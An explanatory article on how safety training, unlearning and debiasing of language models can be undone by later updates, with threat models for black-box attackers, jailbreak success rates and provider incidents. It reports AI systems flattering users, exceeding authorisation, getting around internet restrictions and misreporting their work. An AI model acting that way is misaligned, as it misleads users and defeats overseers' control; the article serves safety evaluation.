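# Recovering suppressed unsafe behaviour after later safety updates to a language model

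## How do providers suppress unsafe behaviour in a language model?

A large language model generates text in response to a user's prompt. The companies that offer these models, called providers, train them to refuse some requests, such as requests for help making a weapon, and to avoid reproducing certain private data. Providers keep updating a model after its release, for example to fix a safety problem, then a privacy problem, then biased answers. A later update can weaken an earlier one, and a user who can only send prompts and read answers may then recover behaviour that the provider had suppressed. How much the user can recover depends on how the provider suppressed it.

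### Training after the main training

A language model is a neural network, a very large set of connected units arranged in layers. Each connection has a strength, called its weight, and the weights together determine what text the model produces. A training procedure sets the weights automatically, adjusting them over many examples to bring the outputs closer to what the developer wants.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the science by more than 100 independent experts, describes two main stages of training. In pre-training, the model acquires broad knowledge as developers run billions or trillions of examples through it over weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, developers refine the model, using less computing power and a good deal of human labour. They also do this kind of work after release, because fine-tuning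 (further training on new data) lets them change the model without repeating pre-training. The term "post-training update" covers any such change to the weights, before or after release.

Providers do much of the safety work in post-training, because pre-training text comes from people with varied aims and abilities, and a model trained on it can reproduce the bad parts along with the good. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) gives a harmless example. If half of all people believe a misconception, a model should have information about it but should not assert it in half of its answers. Post-training has to select the wanted behaviour from the much wider range the model is capable of.

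### Training a model to refuse

The established way to select safe behaviour over unsafe behaviour is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, and the developer fits a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer people will prefer. The developer then trains the language model by trial and error to get high scores from the reward model, with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point.

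Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, pursues the same objective without the reward model. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) lists simpler implementation and steadier training as the gains. Each training example consists of a prompt x, a preferred answer and a dispreferred one. For safety training, the preferred answer follows the provider's safety rules and the dispreferred answer contains unsafe content. A frozen copy of the model, the reference model, serves as the baseline, and training minimises this quantity:

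loss = −log σ( β × [ log( new(preferred | x) / ref(preferred | x) ) − log( new(dispreferred | x) / ref(dispreferred | x) ) ] )

Here "new" is the probability that the model in training gives to an answer, "ref" is the probability that the reference model gives to it, σ is a function that maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and β sets how strongly the method keeps the model in training close to the reference model. The loss falls as the preferred answer gains probability relative to the dispreferred one. The method gives the most weight to pairs that the model currently ranks in the wrong order.

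The formula comes from an older result about the best possible outcome of such training, and that result bears directly on what suppression is. If r(x, y) is the reward for answer y to prompt x, the ideal new model is

new(y | x) = ref(y | x) × exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

where Z(x) only makes the probabilities add up to 1. In other words, the ideal new model is the old model with its answers reweighted. Take a harmful request to which the old model has just two possible answers, a harmful one with probability 40% and a refusal with probability 60%. Let the refusal earn 0.5 more reward, and let β be 0.1. The odds then shift by a factor of exp(5), or about 148, and the harmful answer drops from 40% to roughly 1 in 220. It is now rare. No finite difference in reward brings it to zero. (These numbers are invented, and real training only approximates the ideal, especially on prompts unlike those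 in the training data.)

Unlike DPO, which works from a fixed list of answers, adversarial training uses attacks designed to elicit harmful behaviour. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), an earlier instalment of the same series, describes a two-step process in which developers create these attacks and then train the model to resist them. Attacks can also target the lists of numbers into which a language model first converts its input. Continuous adversarial training (CAT) alters these numbers directly, in whatever direction most weakens the model's safe behaviour, while training the model to answer safely anyway. Any adversarial training covers only the attacks developers thought to include and others close to them, and Bengio and colleagues report that attackers routinely devise new ones that work on new models.

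### Unlearning and debiasing

Refusals address requests that a provider does not want the model to fulfil. Other fixes address what the model has learned. For example, a person may ask a provider to remove personal data that the model has already trained on. Retraining from scratch without the data would be extremely expensive, so researchers have developed unlearning, which is further training meant to remove the influence of particular data or knowledge.

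In *Defenses at Odds*, Meng, Chen and colleagues (2026) applied two unlearning methods to six open models of roughly one to eight billion weights. Negative preference optimisation (NPO) resembles DPO without the preferred answers. It treats the material to be forgotten as dispreferred and lowers its probability relative to a frozen reference model. Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) instead trains the model's internal activity to move towards a fixed random target when the input concerns the material to be forgotten, and to stay close to what it was before on other material. To know exactly what the models had to forget, Meng and colleagues first taught them facts about fictional authors, then measured how much of the correct answers the models could still predict. On the smallest model from Meta's Llama family, that score fell from 0.70 to 0.07 after either method.

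Debiasing reduces a model's preference for stereotypes. Meng and colleagues measured this preference with pairs of sentences, one stereotypical and one the opposite. A model with no overall leaning prefers the stereotype in 50% of pairs. The risk score is the distance from 50 divided by 50, so a model that prefers the stereotype in 65% of pairs scores 0.30. One of their two debiasing methods, Unbias, is a form of unlearning aimed at stereotypical associations. In the other, task-vector editing, the developer trains a deliberately more biased copy of the model, subtracts the original weights from the copy's weights to get the "direction" of bias, and then subtracts a scaled version of that difference from the weights of the model being debiased.

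### Filters outside the weights

The methods described so far all change the model's weights, but providers also put protections around the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes an AI model from an AI system, which is the product people use. For example, GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and content processing. A system can include filters, which are separate programs that check prompts before they reach the model or answers before they reach the user, and block those that look harmful. Providers can also monitor a model's internal activity, or the intermediate reasoning that some models write out before they answer. Bengio and colleagues use the term defence-in-depth for layering such measures so that if one fails, another may still catch the problem.

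A user who gets a refusal often cannot tell whether it came from the model or from an external filter. The distinction matters to the provider because an update to the weights leaves the filter in place. If the update weakens refusal training, the filter can still block the same answers, so a test of the model without the filter will show a loss of protection that users of the product may never encounter. The reverse can happen when a provider loosens the filter without changing the weights.

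### Jailbreaks and the attack success rate

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce content it was trained to refuse. Some jailbreaks take considerable skill to make, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that users can still sometimes get harmful outputs just by rephrasing a request or splitting it into smaller steps.

Researchers usually measure a model's resistance by its attack success rate, the share of test prompts that draw a harmful answer. If a tester sends 200 prompts and a judge marks 30 of the answers as harmful, the rate is 30/200, or 15%. If the same prompts draw 50 harmful answers after an update, the rate has risen to 25%.

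The rate of harmful answers can only be interpreted alongside the prompts and the judge used to measure it. Meng and colleagues used 404 prompts and had another language model score each answer, counting any score above 3 as harmful. They kept only prompts that had initially drawn a harmful answer from at least one of their six models, which raises the absolute rates. They averaged over three runs because a model picks its words partly at random and may refuse a prompt once but give a harmful answer the next time. On the smallest Llama model, the rate was 65% before any defence, 47% after DPO and 30% after CAT. These are large reductions, but even after CAT the model still gave harmful answers to almost a third of these deliberately difficult prompts.

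Attack success rates also depend on how many tries the attacker gets. Bengio and colleagues cite developers' own figures, in which attackers using inputs designed to circumvent safeguards succeeded about half the time when given ten tries against models released between April 2024 and July 2025. If the tries were independent, a success rate of only 7% per try would produce that result (1 − 0.93¹⁰ ≈ 0.52). They are probably not independent, since an attacker can adjust after each failure, but a behaviour that looks rare in a single-try test may still be easy to elicit with repeated tries.

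### Suppression and removal

A low attack success rate shows that a model seldom gives harmful answers, but it doesn't show whether the model has lost the ability to give them. *Unforgotten Safety* (Alssum, Itani and colleagues, 2025) likewise defines safety alignment by behaviour, as complying with ordinary prompts and refusing harmful ones. A model that contains no information about nerve agents and a model that contains a great deal but always declines to share it would both meet this definition.

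The most direct way to remove an ability entirely is to take the harmful material out of the pre-training data, so that the model never learns it. Bengio and colleagues consider this promising, with reservations. Developers can hardly be sure of finding every harmful passage in such large datasets, and the approach seems to work better against complex abilities, such as assistance with weapons, than against simple ones, such as writing offensive text. It can also remove abilities the provider wants to sell. Much of the coding ability that makes a model useful to programmers also makes it useful to people who attack computer systems, so a provider will usually keep the ability and try to restrict its use.

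Refusal training therefore suppresses a behaviour, meaning that it makes the behaviour rare. The DPO formula suggests that it can do so by reweighting answers that the model could already give. Unlearning aims to remove the behaviour, but it is doubtful whether it succeeds. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples reversed unlearning. Debiasing falls somewhere in between, since a preference between two sentences is hardly an ability that a model could lose. The distinction matters because weights change after a defence is added, and a later update can bring back a behaviour that an earlier one had only made rare, without teaching the model anything harmful.

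### Regressions in software and in models

In software, a regression is a bug in which a working feature stops working after a change, often one made to fix a different fault. To catch regressions, programmers usually rerun the old tests along with the new ones after every change, a practice called regression testing. In a language model, a regression happens when an update brings back a risk that an earlier defence had reduced. For example, a provider might train a model to refuse harmful requests, later make it unlearn someone's personal data, and find that its refusals have become less reliable.

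A model update is harder to inspect than a software patch. A patch alters chosen lines of a program. Those lines can have unexpected effects elsewhere, but the programmer has an exact, readable list of what changed and can often reverse one piece without the rest. A developer who fine-tunes a model can compare the weights before and after, but the result is a list of perhaps billions of small numerical differences, none of them labelled "refusal" or "privacy". The same weights contribute to many kinds of answer, so training that lowers the probability of one person's address may shift weights that refusals also depend on. The training objective will not measure this damage unless the developer has included refusals in it. Alssum and colleagues treat the loss of safety during later fine-tuning as a case of catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network loses an earlier skill while training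 on a new one. Their experiments customised models for ordinary tasks such as mathematics and coding. Meng and colleagues found that adding a later defence can also cause a loss of safety.

Testing also differs, because a software test normally passes or fails, while a protection in a model weakens by degrees, as in the change from 15% to 25% in the example above. A tester who tries a few prompts after an update could easily see only refusals.

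## Who is the attacker, and what counts as success?

A regression becomes a security problem when someone can find it and use it. Security researchers use a threat model to describe what an attacker wants, knows and can do. The US standards institute NIST (2025) uses similar criteria to organise its taxonomy of attacks on machine-learning systems. The threat model determines what an experiment can show, because a language model that is easy to attack with access to its weights may be quite hard to attack through a chat window.

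The first version of *Defenses at Odds* (Meng et al., May 2026) sets out a threat model for regressions. In it, a provider adds defences to a model one after another, and a black-box user can send queries and read answers but cannot see or change the system that produces them. The user knows that providers routinely update their models and looks for unsafe behaviour that an update has made possible again, but plays no part in the update.

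### Capabilities

Apostol Vassilev, presenting the NIST taxonomy, lists the capabilities an attacker may have: control over the training set, the model or the source code, and query access. The black-box user has only query access. Meng and colleagues assume that this user has no access to the weights, the training data or the gradients. Gradients show how a small change to the input or the weights would change the output, and many automated attacks use them as a guide. Meng and colleagues also assume that the user does not know the defence pipeline, meaning which defences the provider has applied and in what order. Without this knowledge, the user can hardly predict where to look for a weakened protection, because the same later defence can weaken one earlier protection and strengthen another.

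Besides querying the model, a user can compare its answers with past ones, for example by saving a set of prompts and replies in March and sending the same prompts again in April. Some research on unlearning studies a stronger attacker. In *When Machine Unlearning Jeopardizes Privacy* (2020), the attacker can query both the original model and the unlearned one, and compares their outputs on the same item. If the outputs match, the model has not unlearned that item and the attacker moves on. A difference is a clue that the item was in the training data, which the removal should have hidden.

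Whether an attacker can realistically compare the old and new models depends on how long the old one stays available. *Machine Unlearning* (2024), a survey, reports that comparing more versions of a model reveals more about the changed data, but that access to both versions is sometimes impractical. *Dual-View Inference Attack* (2025) argues that people who request data removal typically see both versions because they need to check that the removal worked. *Label Leakage Attacks in Machine Unlearning* (2026) instead assumes that the provider takes the old model offline immediately.

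The user in Meng and colleagues' threat model has the old model's answers even if the old model is no longer available. These saved answers are less useful than access to the model, because the user can only compare prompts they sent before the update. Answers also vary between attempts, so a single changed answer is weak evidence that the model has changed. To tell an attack success rate of 15% from one of 25% by the usual statistical standards (a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real rise), the user would need about 250 answers from before the update and 250 from after it.

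The user also knows that updates happen, which is a modest assumption. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) reports 37 suspected changes across 189 endpoints (the addresses at which programs query a model) monitored for more than four months. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) presents a method that detects small changes from output text alone, at about a thirtieth of the cost of the next cheapest black-box method. Such monitoring can show a user when a model may have changed, but not what changed or whether the change was related to safety.

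### Objectives

The user in this threat model may want harmful answers, private or unlearned data, or biased output. NIST's classes of attack on generative AI include misuse, which covers harmful answers, and privacy attacks, which cover private data. Biased output does not clearly fit these classes. The tests in the revised paper also match what a user could do more closely for some objectives than for others.

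For harmful answers, the match is fairly close. The model writes up to 256 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), and a judge rates the text. *CodeMimicry* (2026), a study of jailbreaks, sensibly counts an attack as successful only if the model provides substantive harmful content. A vague or useless reply is a failure for the attacker, even if a crude test would count it as a success because the model didn't refuse.

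The test for private data is further from what a user could do. The evaluator gives the model a question together with the correct answer, and checks at each position whether the model's best guess matches the next token of that answer. The score is the share of the answer, counting back from its end, that the model guesses without a mistake. If the answer has ten tokens and the last wrong guess is at the third, the score is 0.7. Running this test requires the answer, which an attacker lacks, so the score measures what the model retains and only indirectly what a user could get out of it. For example, a model might complete someone's address correctly once it has the street name, but never produce the street name when asked.

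An attacker would probably gain little from eliciting biased output, and the harm falls mostly on the people being stereotyped. Someone might want to mass-produce derogatory text or embarrass the provider, but the sentence-pair test measures neither. It also counts a preference against the stereotype as risk, so a model that prefers the stereotype in 40% of pairs scores the same as one that prefers it in 60%. A user could not detect such a shift in preference from a handful of answers. Bias that returns after an update is still a fault in the product, but it does harm whether or not anyone tries to elicit it.

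### Conditions for a recovery

Whatever the objective, a user has recovered suppressed behaviour only if all of the following hold:

- The model could produce the behaviour before the defence.
- The defence made the behaviour rare.
- A later update made it more common again.
- The behaviour reaches the user.
- The user can recognise it.

These conditions exclude new abilities and deliberate changes of policy. If an update makes a model better at finding software flaws and people misuse that ability, the provider has a new risk, but nobody has recovered suppressed behaviour. *MASCing* (te Lintelo, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which presents a method for adjusting a model's behaviour without retraining it, points out that a company may decide to permit content that its model previously refused. A user who then gets such content is using the product as the provider intends.

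Researchers can check the conditions that concern the model by comparing checkpoints, the saved weights at successive points in a sequence of updates. Call the model M0 before any defence, M1 after one defence and M2 after two, and let S be the measured risk that the first defence targets. Meng and colleagues express the regression as a share of what that defence had achieved, the Relative Regression Rate (RRR):

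RRR = ( S(M2) − S(M1) ) / ( S(M0) − S(M1) )

An RRR of 0 means the later update reversed none of the reduction, and an RRR of 1 means the risk returned to its original level. A negative value means the later update lowered the risk further. On the smallest Llama model, DPO lowered the attack success rate from 65.4% to 46.7%. Unlearning with RMU then raised it to 52.5%, reversing 5.8 points of the 18.7-point reduction, so the RRR is 0.31.

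Whether the behaviour reaches the user depends on the rest of the system. Suppose an update raises the chance of a harmful answer from 1% to 3% per try, and the user makes 20 independent tries. The chance of getting at least one harmful answer rises from 18% to 46%. If an external filter blocks nine in ten harmful answers, the chance that at least one reaches the user rises only from 2% to 6%. These numbers are invented, and a real filter would miss some kinds of answer more than others. The provider may also suspend an account that keeps sending such prompts.

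An attacker can easily recognise offensive text as a success, but private data is harder to verify. If a model gives out a home address, it may have reproduced the address from its training data or made it up. The person who asked for the address to be removed can tell immediately, but a stranger needs another source. Some attackers can learn more by comparing the model before and after a removal. *Dual-View Inference Attack* reports that when a provider removes a set of data, the model's predictions stay largely stable for the remaining training data but are more likely to change for data it was never trained on. Comparing the two versions therefore helps an attacker infer whose records are still in the training data, including those of people who never requested removal.

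### Measured regressions and actual attacks

In the first version of their paper, Meng and colleagues count a measured regression as a successful attack, but nobody in their experiments attacks a model through a live interface. They apply two defences in sequence to open-weight models (144 such compositions in all) and score the checkpoints on fixed test sets. These tests can establish whether a later update brought a behaviour back, but the researchers assume that the behaviour would reach a user and that the user would recognise it.

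This shortcut has some merit because the harmful prompts stay the same, so a rise in harmful answers means that a user could get more of them without any skill or knowledge of the update. But it also counts every rise as a success, whatever its size. In the Llama example, a user needs about two prompts per harmful answer both before and after the later update. On the larger Qwen model, CAT had lowered the attack success rate to 0.6%, and task-vector editing then raised it to 28.7%, so the number of prompts per harmful answer fell from about 170 to between three and four. Yet the RRR is 0.42, not much higher than Llama's 0.31, because it is a share of the original reduction and does not reflect how rare the behaviour had become. Both figures come from single training runs, but if they hold up, the regression would be obvious to a user of the Qwen model and barely noticeable in Llama.

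The revised paper has no threat-model section. Meng and colleagues now ask whether successive defences are compatible. They look for defence conflicts, in which a later defence lowers the risk it targets but the risk lowered by an earlier defence rises again. An attacker would not care whether the later defence lowered its target risk, but in the revised results it did so in every case where the earlier protection regressed, so the narrower definition excludes none of these cases. The new framing suits the experiments better because it makes no claim about anyone exploiting the result. The first version's black-box user remains a hypothesis, which the measurements make plausible but do not test.

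### An attacker who knows the defence

te Lintelo and colleagues do test an attacker, though against a single defence with no later update. Their method applies to mixture-of-experts models, which route each token through a few of many sub-networks called experts. A fixed mask shifts the choice of experts, for instance towards those associated with safe answers, and leaves the weights alone. The attacker has query access only. Following Kerckhoffs's principle, that a defence should hold even against someone who knows how it works, te Lintelo and colleagues assume that the attacker knows that MASCing is in place and how it operates, but not the mask itself or the data behind it. The attacker adapts to the model's answers within a fixed query budget and succeeds if any answer is harmful.

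The attacker was another language model, GPT-4.1, which pursued 100 harmful objectives with five independent attempts at each and up to ten rounds of conversation per attempt. On average, three open models withstood the attack on 30.7% of the objectives without the mask and 74.3% with it. The masked models withstood 86.0% of non-adaptive conversations. The two tests used different requests, so adaptation may not explain the whole 12-point difference, but the difference is still a reason not to judge a defence by fixed prompts alone.

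The user in Meng and colleagues' threat model knows much less. How much knowledge to assume depends on the claim. An attack that needs no inside knowledge is more worrying, so a claim of danger is stronger if the attacker knows little. A claim of protection is stronger if the defence holds against an attacker who knows a great deal, because a defence that relies on secrecy may fail once people learn about it. The first version of *Defenses at Odds* makes a claim of danger, so it is reasonable to assume an attacker who knows little.

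The lack of a query budget in those experiments is a bigger problem. Meng and colleagues average the harmful answers over all prompts and runs, whereas te Lintelo and colleagues count an objective as broken if any one of five attempts succeeds, which generally gives a higher figure for the same model. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to prefer the second rule, which is that an attack needs only one successful path, while a repair has to cover every place the harm could recur. The paper is about AI systems that update their own memory and tools, but the same asymmetry holds for a chat model. A persistent user would probably get more harmful answers from both M1 and M2 than fixed prompts suggest. Neither Meng's paper nor te Lintelo's shows whether persistence would widen or narrow the gap between M1 and M2, which is what matters for a regression.

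### Attackers who do not need a regression

Someone who can fine-tune a model can weaken its protections without waiting for the provider to do so. *LLMs Can Unlearn Refusal with Only 1,000 Benign Samples* (2026) reports that further training on harmless examples lowered the safety scores of several models. Usefulness generally fell less, although some models, such as GPT-oss, lost a good deal of that too. This attacker needs the weights or a fine-tuning service and chooses the training, whereas a black-box user can only work with the model as the provider has updated it. Fine-tuning results show that protections can be fragile, but they are weak evidence that a provider's own safety update will break them.

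Ordinary users can sometimes influence an update as well. Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Hypnosis*, found that when a provider trains on user feedback, a single user could change the model's behaviour for everyone through prompts and votes on its answers. The changes included false facts and less secure code. *Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning* (2026) describes an attacker who files legitimate removal requests, and shows how carrying them out properly can damage the model's knowledge of something no request named. In principle, someone could file removal requests hoping that the unlearning would also weaken refusals. That would combine this attack with the one Meng and colleagues describe, in which the user waits for updates but doesn't influence them.

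A user has a simpler job if the provider still offers an older version of the model. A snapshot is a dated version that does not change, so it lacks any fixes the provider made later. No defence ever suppressed the behaviour in that version, so the user is not recovering suppressed behaviour. The provider can end the exposure by withdrawing the snapshot, whereas repairing a regression in the weights takes another update, which could cause another regression.

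The attacker who looks for a new jailbreak is the hardest to tell apart from the one who looks for a regression. In *CodeMimicry* this attacker can query the model but cannot see its weights, gradients, training data or safety filters, which is almost exactly the position of Meng and colleagues' user. Unlike a regression, a new jailbreak exploits a gap that the defence never covered, and would work even if the provider had never updated the model. Updates can also hurt this attacker by making a previously effective prompt useless, as *Automated jailbreak attack targeting multiple defense strategies* (2026) notes.

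A prompt that works today may exploit either kind of weakness, and an outsider cannot tell which from its success alone. A new automated campaign does not distinguish them either. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) used one to find that Fable 5.1 had lost most of the robustness that Fable 5 had gained, which shows that the release was weaker but not that anyone recovered a particular behaviour. Testing for recovery requires running the same prompt many times on the models from before and after the update. The provider can do this at any time, but a black-box user can do it only if the old model is still available or they saved enough of its answers.

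## How do providers update deployed models, and what can users see?

To compare a model before and after an update, users have to know which version they are using. Developers who query a model from their own programs can often choose an exact version. Users of chat products usually see only a name such as "GPT-4o", and the provider can replace the model while keeping the name.

### Fixed versions and moving names

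Programs query a model through an application programming interface (API), and every request includes a model name. OpenAI has offered developers dated names, such as gpt-4o-2024-08-06, which each refer to one snapshot of a model, and plain names, such as gpt-4o, which are aliases for one of the snapshots. OpenAI can point an alias to a newer snapshot, so a program that uses the alias may start getting answers from different weights even though nobody has edited the program. For a time, developers could also use chatgpt-4o-latest, which pointed to whatever version of GPT-4o was running in ChatGPT.

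Providers eventually retire their snapshots. Anthropic, for example, promises at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model. After that, requests to the model fail, so an outsider who wants its answers for a later comparison has to collect them beforehand.

A snapshot fixes the weights, but the answers a user gets also depend on filters and on the system prompt, which is instructions that the model receives before the user's text. OpenAI appears to manage its filters separately from its models. One of the safety reports listed on its *Deployment safety* page covers only a classifier for images of child sexual abuse. In *Combatting adversarial distillation*, OpenAI reports a test of attacks that try to extract a model's private reasoning. The attacks succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra "with its original safeguards" and 0.2% against the later GPT-6.2 Astra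 with updated safeguards. The phrase "original safeguards" suggests that the safeguards around a model can change while the model stays the same. The improvement can't be attributed to the new model alone, because the safeguards changed too.

### Staged release

Users don't all get a new model at the same time or in the same form. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it first gave access to a limited set of organisations and promised it to paying users and API developers "in the coming days", as Axios reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI had already said that only a group of testers could initially use the model for advanced cybersecurity work. It kept a similar arrangement for GPT-6.2 Astra in November. According to passages quoted in thezvi's blog post *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI planned to offer a version with fewer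 cybersecurity refusals only to a small, separately approved group.

The same model can also refuse a prompt from one user and answer it for another with the same access. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra describes a refusal boundary that the company can make stricter for users it flags as potentially high risk. This is a sensible precaution, but it makes regressions harder to detect from outside. Someone who keeps sending harmful prompts to check whether the model has changed may be flagged, and could then mistake the stricter treatment for an update.

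### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that was noticeably sycophantic. It flattered users and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI withdrew the update, the best-documented case of a provider doing so, and gives a fairly candid account in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and completed it the next day. By Sunday it could see problems with the model's behaviour. Late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Within a week, ChatGPT users had the old model, the new model, the new model with different instructions, and the old model again. They could notice that the answers had changed but not which part of the system was responsible. Fortune (2025) reported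 that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have tricked the model into revealing its system prompt, compared it with the one used after the rollback, and identified changes that could have caused the flattery. People outside OpenAI could not easily check that claim, and OpenAI attributes the flattery mainly to training.

The update combined several changes, including better use of feedback, memory and more recent data. Each had looked beneficial when tested separately. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable replies. OpenAI's early assessment is that together the changes weakened its primary reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check". If this is right, the case resembles a regression, because later training weakened an existing restraint. It was not a defence conflict, because the changes were meant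 to make the model more useful rather than to reduce another risk.

OpenAI had checked the update in four ways before release:

- fixed sets of test questions on subjects such as mathematics, coding and chat
- hands-on sessions with experienced staff
- safety evaluations
- an A/B test, in which a small number of users got the new model so that the company could compare their reactions with those of other users

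The model did well on the test questions, and users in the A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no deployment test for sycophancy that could have confirmed their impression. OpenAI released the update because of the favourable results and later called this the wrong decision.

The safety evaluations that could block a launch mostly covered direct harm by malicious users, so they were more likely to catch a rise in answers to plainly harmful requests than a rise in flattery. This is somewhat reassuring about the kind of regression an attacker would look for, but only for harms that the tests include. It is more worrying that each change had passed on its own, because a provider that tests a privacy fix and a safety fix separately could also miss a problem that the two cause together.

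After the rollback, OpenAI said it would treat problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a launch even when other measurements looked good. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy and to try an optional early testing phase for some releases. Rollback also has a drawback that wasn't apparent in this case. It removes everything the update improved, so withdrawing an update that contains both a fault and a safety fix brings back the problem that the fix had solved.

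### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI found the problem with GPT-6.1 Astra before release. It had planned to bring the model to ChatGPT and to Codex, its coding product, in October 2026, but dropped the plan in late September after internal tests, as Rai (2026) reported in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*. The model sometimes went beyond what it was authorised to do without checking with the user, and didn't always accurately report what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar" in these respects.

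Most of the detail comes from Jain's interview with the *Wall Street Journal*. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* reports her statement that the model did worse than the previous version on two safety evaluations, which the *Wall Street Journal* did not name. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, the new model had improved at sustaining effort when a task became difficult. OpenAI apparently faced a choice between persistence and staying within limits, because a model that keeps trying is more useful but may also be more inclined to continue when it should stop and ask.

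Some coverage mentions this decision alongside a 20 September incident in which an agent in training got around restrictions on its internet access and reached a public chatbot. Mint notes that OpenAI said the incident involved a different model, so it isn't evidence about what the tests of GPT-6.1 Astra found.

In this case, OpenAI compared a candidate model with its predecessor and treated a decline as a reason not to release it. The case is weak evidence about recovering suppressed behaviour, because the public never had access to the model and the reported problems concern how it carries out tasks, not whether it refuses harmful requests. OpenAI has also released a model despite declines. GPT-6.2 Astra came out on 17 November, nearly two months after OpenAI dropped the earlier model, as Bloomberg reported in *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). In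 the passages thezvi quotes, the company says that GPT-6.2 Astra performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work. OpenAI also saw jailbreak resistance fall and adjusted the refusal boundary in response, which thezvi describes as a partial fix. OpenAI seems to weigh a decline in a safety test against other factors when deciding whether to release a model.

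### Which changes providers announce

*Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) says that many closed models receive silent updates and that companies often patch them in response to new attacks without reporting it, so researchers can't tell which version they have tested. It is a position paper and doesn't count the unreported updates. The GPT-4o update of April 2025 is one clear example. OpenAI did not proactively announce it because it expected the change to be fairly subtle, and later admitted that it had said too little in its release notes. The company has since promised to announce even subtle changes to ChatGPT's models and to explain their known limitations.

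By late 2026 OpenAI was publishing much more, issuing system cards (safety reports that accompany a model) for some updates as well as for new releases. It published three sets of safety information about the smaller model GPT-6 Luna in just over five weeks: an addition to the GPT-6 Astra card on 22 September, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) about an update on 7 October, and an addendum about another update dated 29 October. The 7 October card has sections on jailbreaks, including attempts spread over several turns of conversation. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on 26 October for GPT-6.1 Terra, also has a section on jailbreaks but no separate one on attempts over several turns.

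Such differences make it hard to track one protection across cards. Corrections add to the difficulty, because someone comparing an old copy of a card with a new one could easily mistake a corrected number for a change in the model. In the change log for the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI (2026) reports that it revised some health results on 22 September because it had misconfigured the original test. It also changed some of its alignment tests and added Astra's results on the new versions. Rescoring an existing model on a new test is good practice because it gives later models a fair baseline.

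### Patches or fresh training

Researchers who study regressions have to make assumptions about how providers update deployed models. Meng and colleagues, who add each later defence on top of an earlier one, argue that retraining for every new risk would be too expensive, and that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI explicitly acknowledge this kind of incremental patching in their safety frameworks. But by their description, the emphasis in these frameworks is that safeguards should evolve with a model's capabilities and risks. A provider could do that by adding a filter, restricting access or training a new model, without further training the weights it has already defended.

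OpenAI describes a different procedure for GPT-4o. In the year after launch, the company made five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness, each with new post-training. To post-train a model, OpenAI starts from a pre-trained base model, fine-tunes it on examples of ideal answers, and then applies reinforcement learning with many reward signals, covering correctness, helpfulness, safety and users' preferences. Staff test many small adjustments to this process separately, then combine them into one new model.

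If OpenAI follows the whole procedure for each update, it repeats the refusal training every time, along with the rest of the training. An old protection can still weaken, as the sycophancy case suggests, but this would happen because other goals outweighed it within the same training run, not because later training overwrote it. Meng and colleagues' measure would still work on two successive releases, though the rates they found for stacked defences might not carry over. OpenAI may also make smaller patches between major updates. Its account is from May 2025, so it doesn't establish how the company works now or how other providers work.

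Meng and colleagues name Meta, DeepSeek and OpenAI as typical providers. Meta and DeepSeek have let people download the weights of many of their models, and a provider can't update a copy on someone else's computer. Meng and colleagues' threat model fits a hosted service, where the provider decides which version people use. For such services, OpenAI's documents firmly support the assumption that models change repeatedly after release. The assumption that safety, privacy and fairness fixes accumulate through separate rounds of training is plausible but poorly documented.

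### Detecting a change from outside

An outsider can test for a change without relying on announcements. Single answers vary too much to be useful, but the frequencies of different answers should stay about the same if nothing has changed. Suppose someone asks a model to name an animal 100 times in March and 100 times in April, with the same settings. It answers "cat" 60 times in March and 42 times in April. To see whether chance could explain the gap, the tester mixes all 200 answers together, splits them at random into two groups of 100, and repeats this thousands of times. A gap of 18 or more turns up in fewer than 2% of the splits, so the model, or something around it, has probably changed. (These numbers are invented.)

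Small changes are much harder to detect this way. If the true frequency of "cat" had fallen only from 60% to 58%, the tester would need about 9,500 answers from each month to detect the change by the usual statistical standards. Some interfaces also report the probability the model gave each token, so the tester can see a probability move from 0.60 to 0.58 without estimating it from thousands of answers. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* uses these reported probabilities to monitor models. The probabilities vary a little from one request to the next, so the tester still has to average over repeated requests.

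Frequent testing produces false alarms. Someone who tests every day and accepts a 1% risk of a false alarm each time should expect three or four a year even if the provider changes nothing. A tester can reduce the number by requiring stronger evidence or by repeating the test after each alarm.

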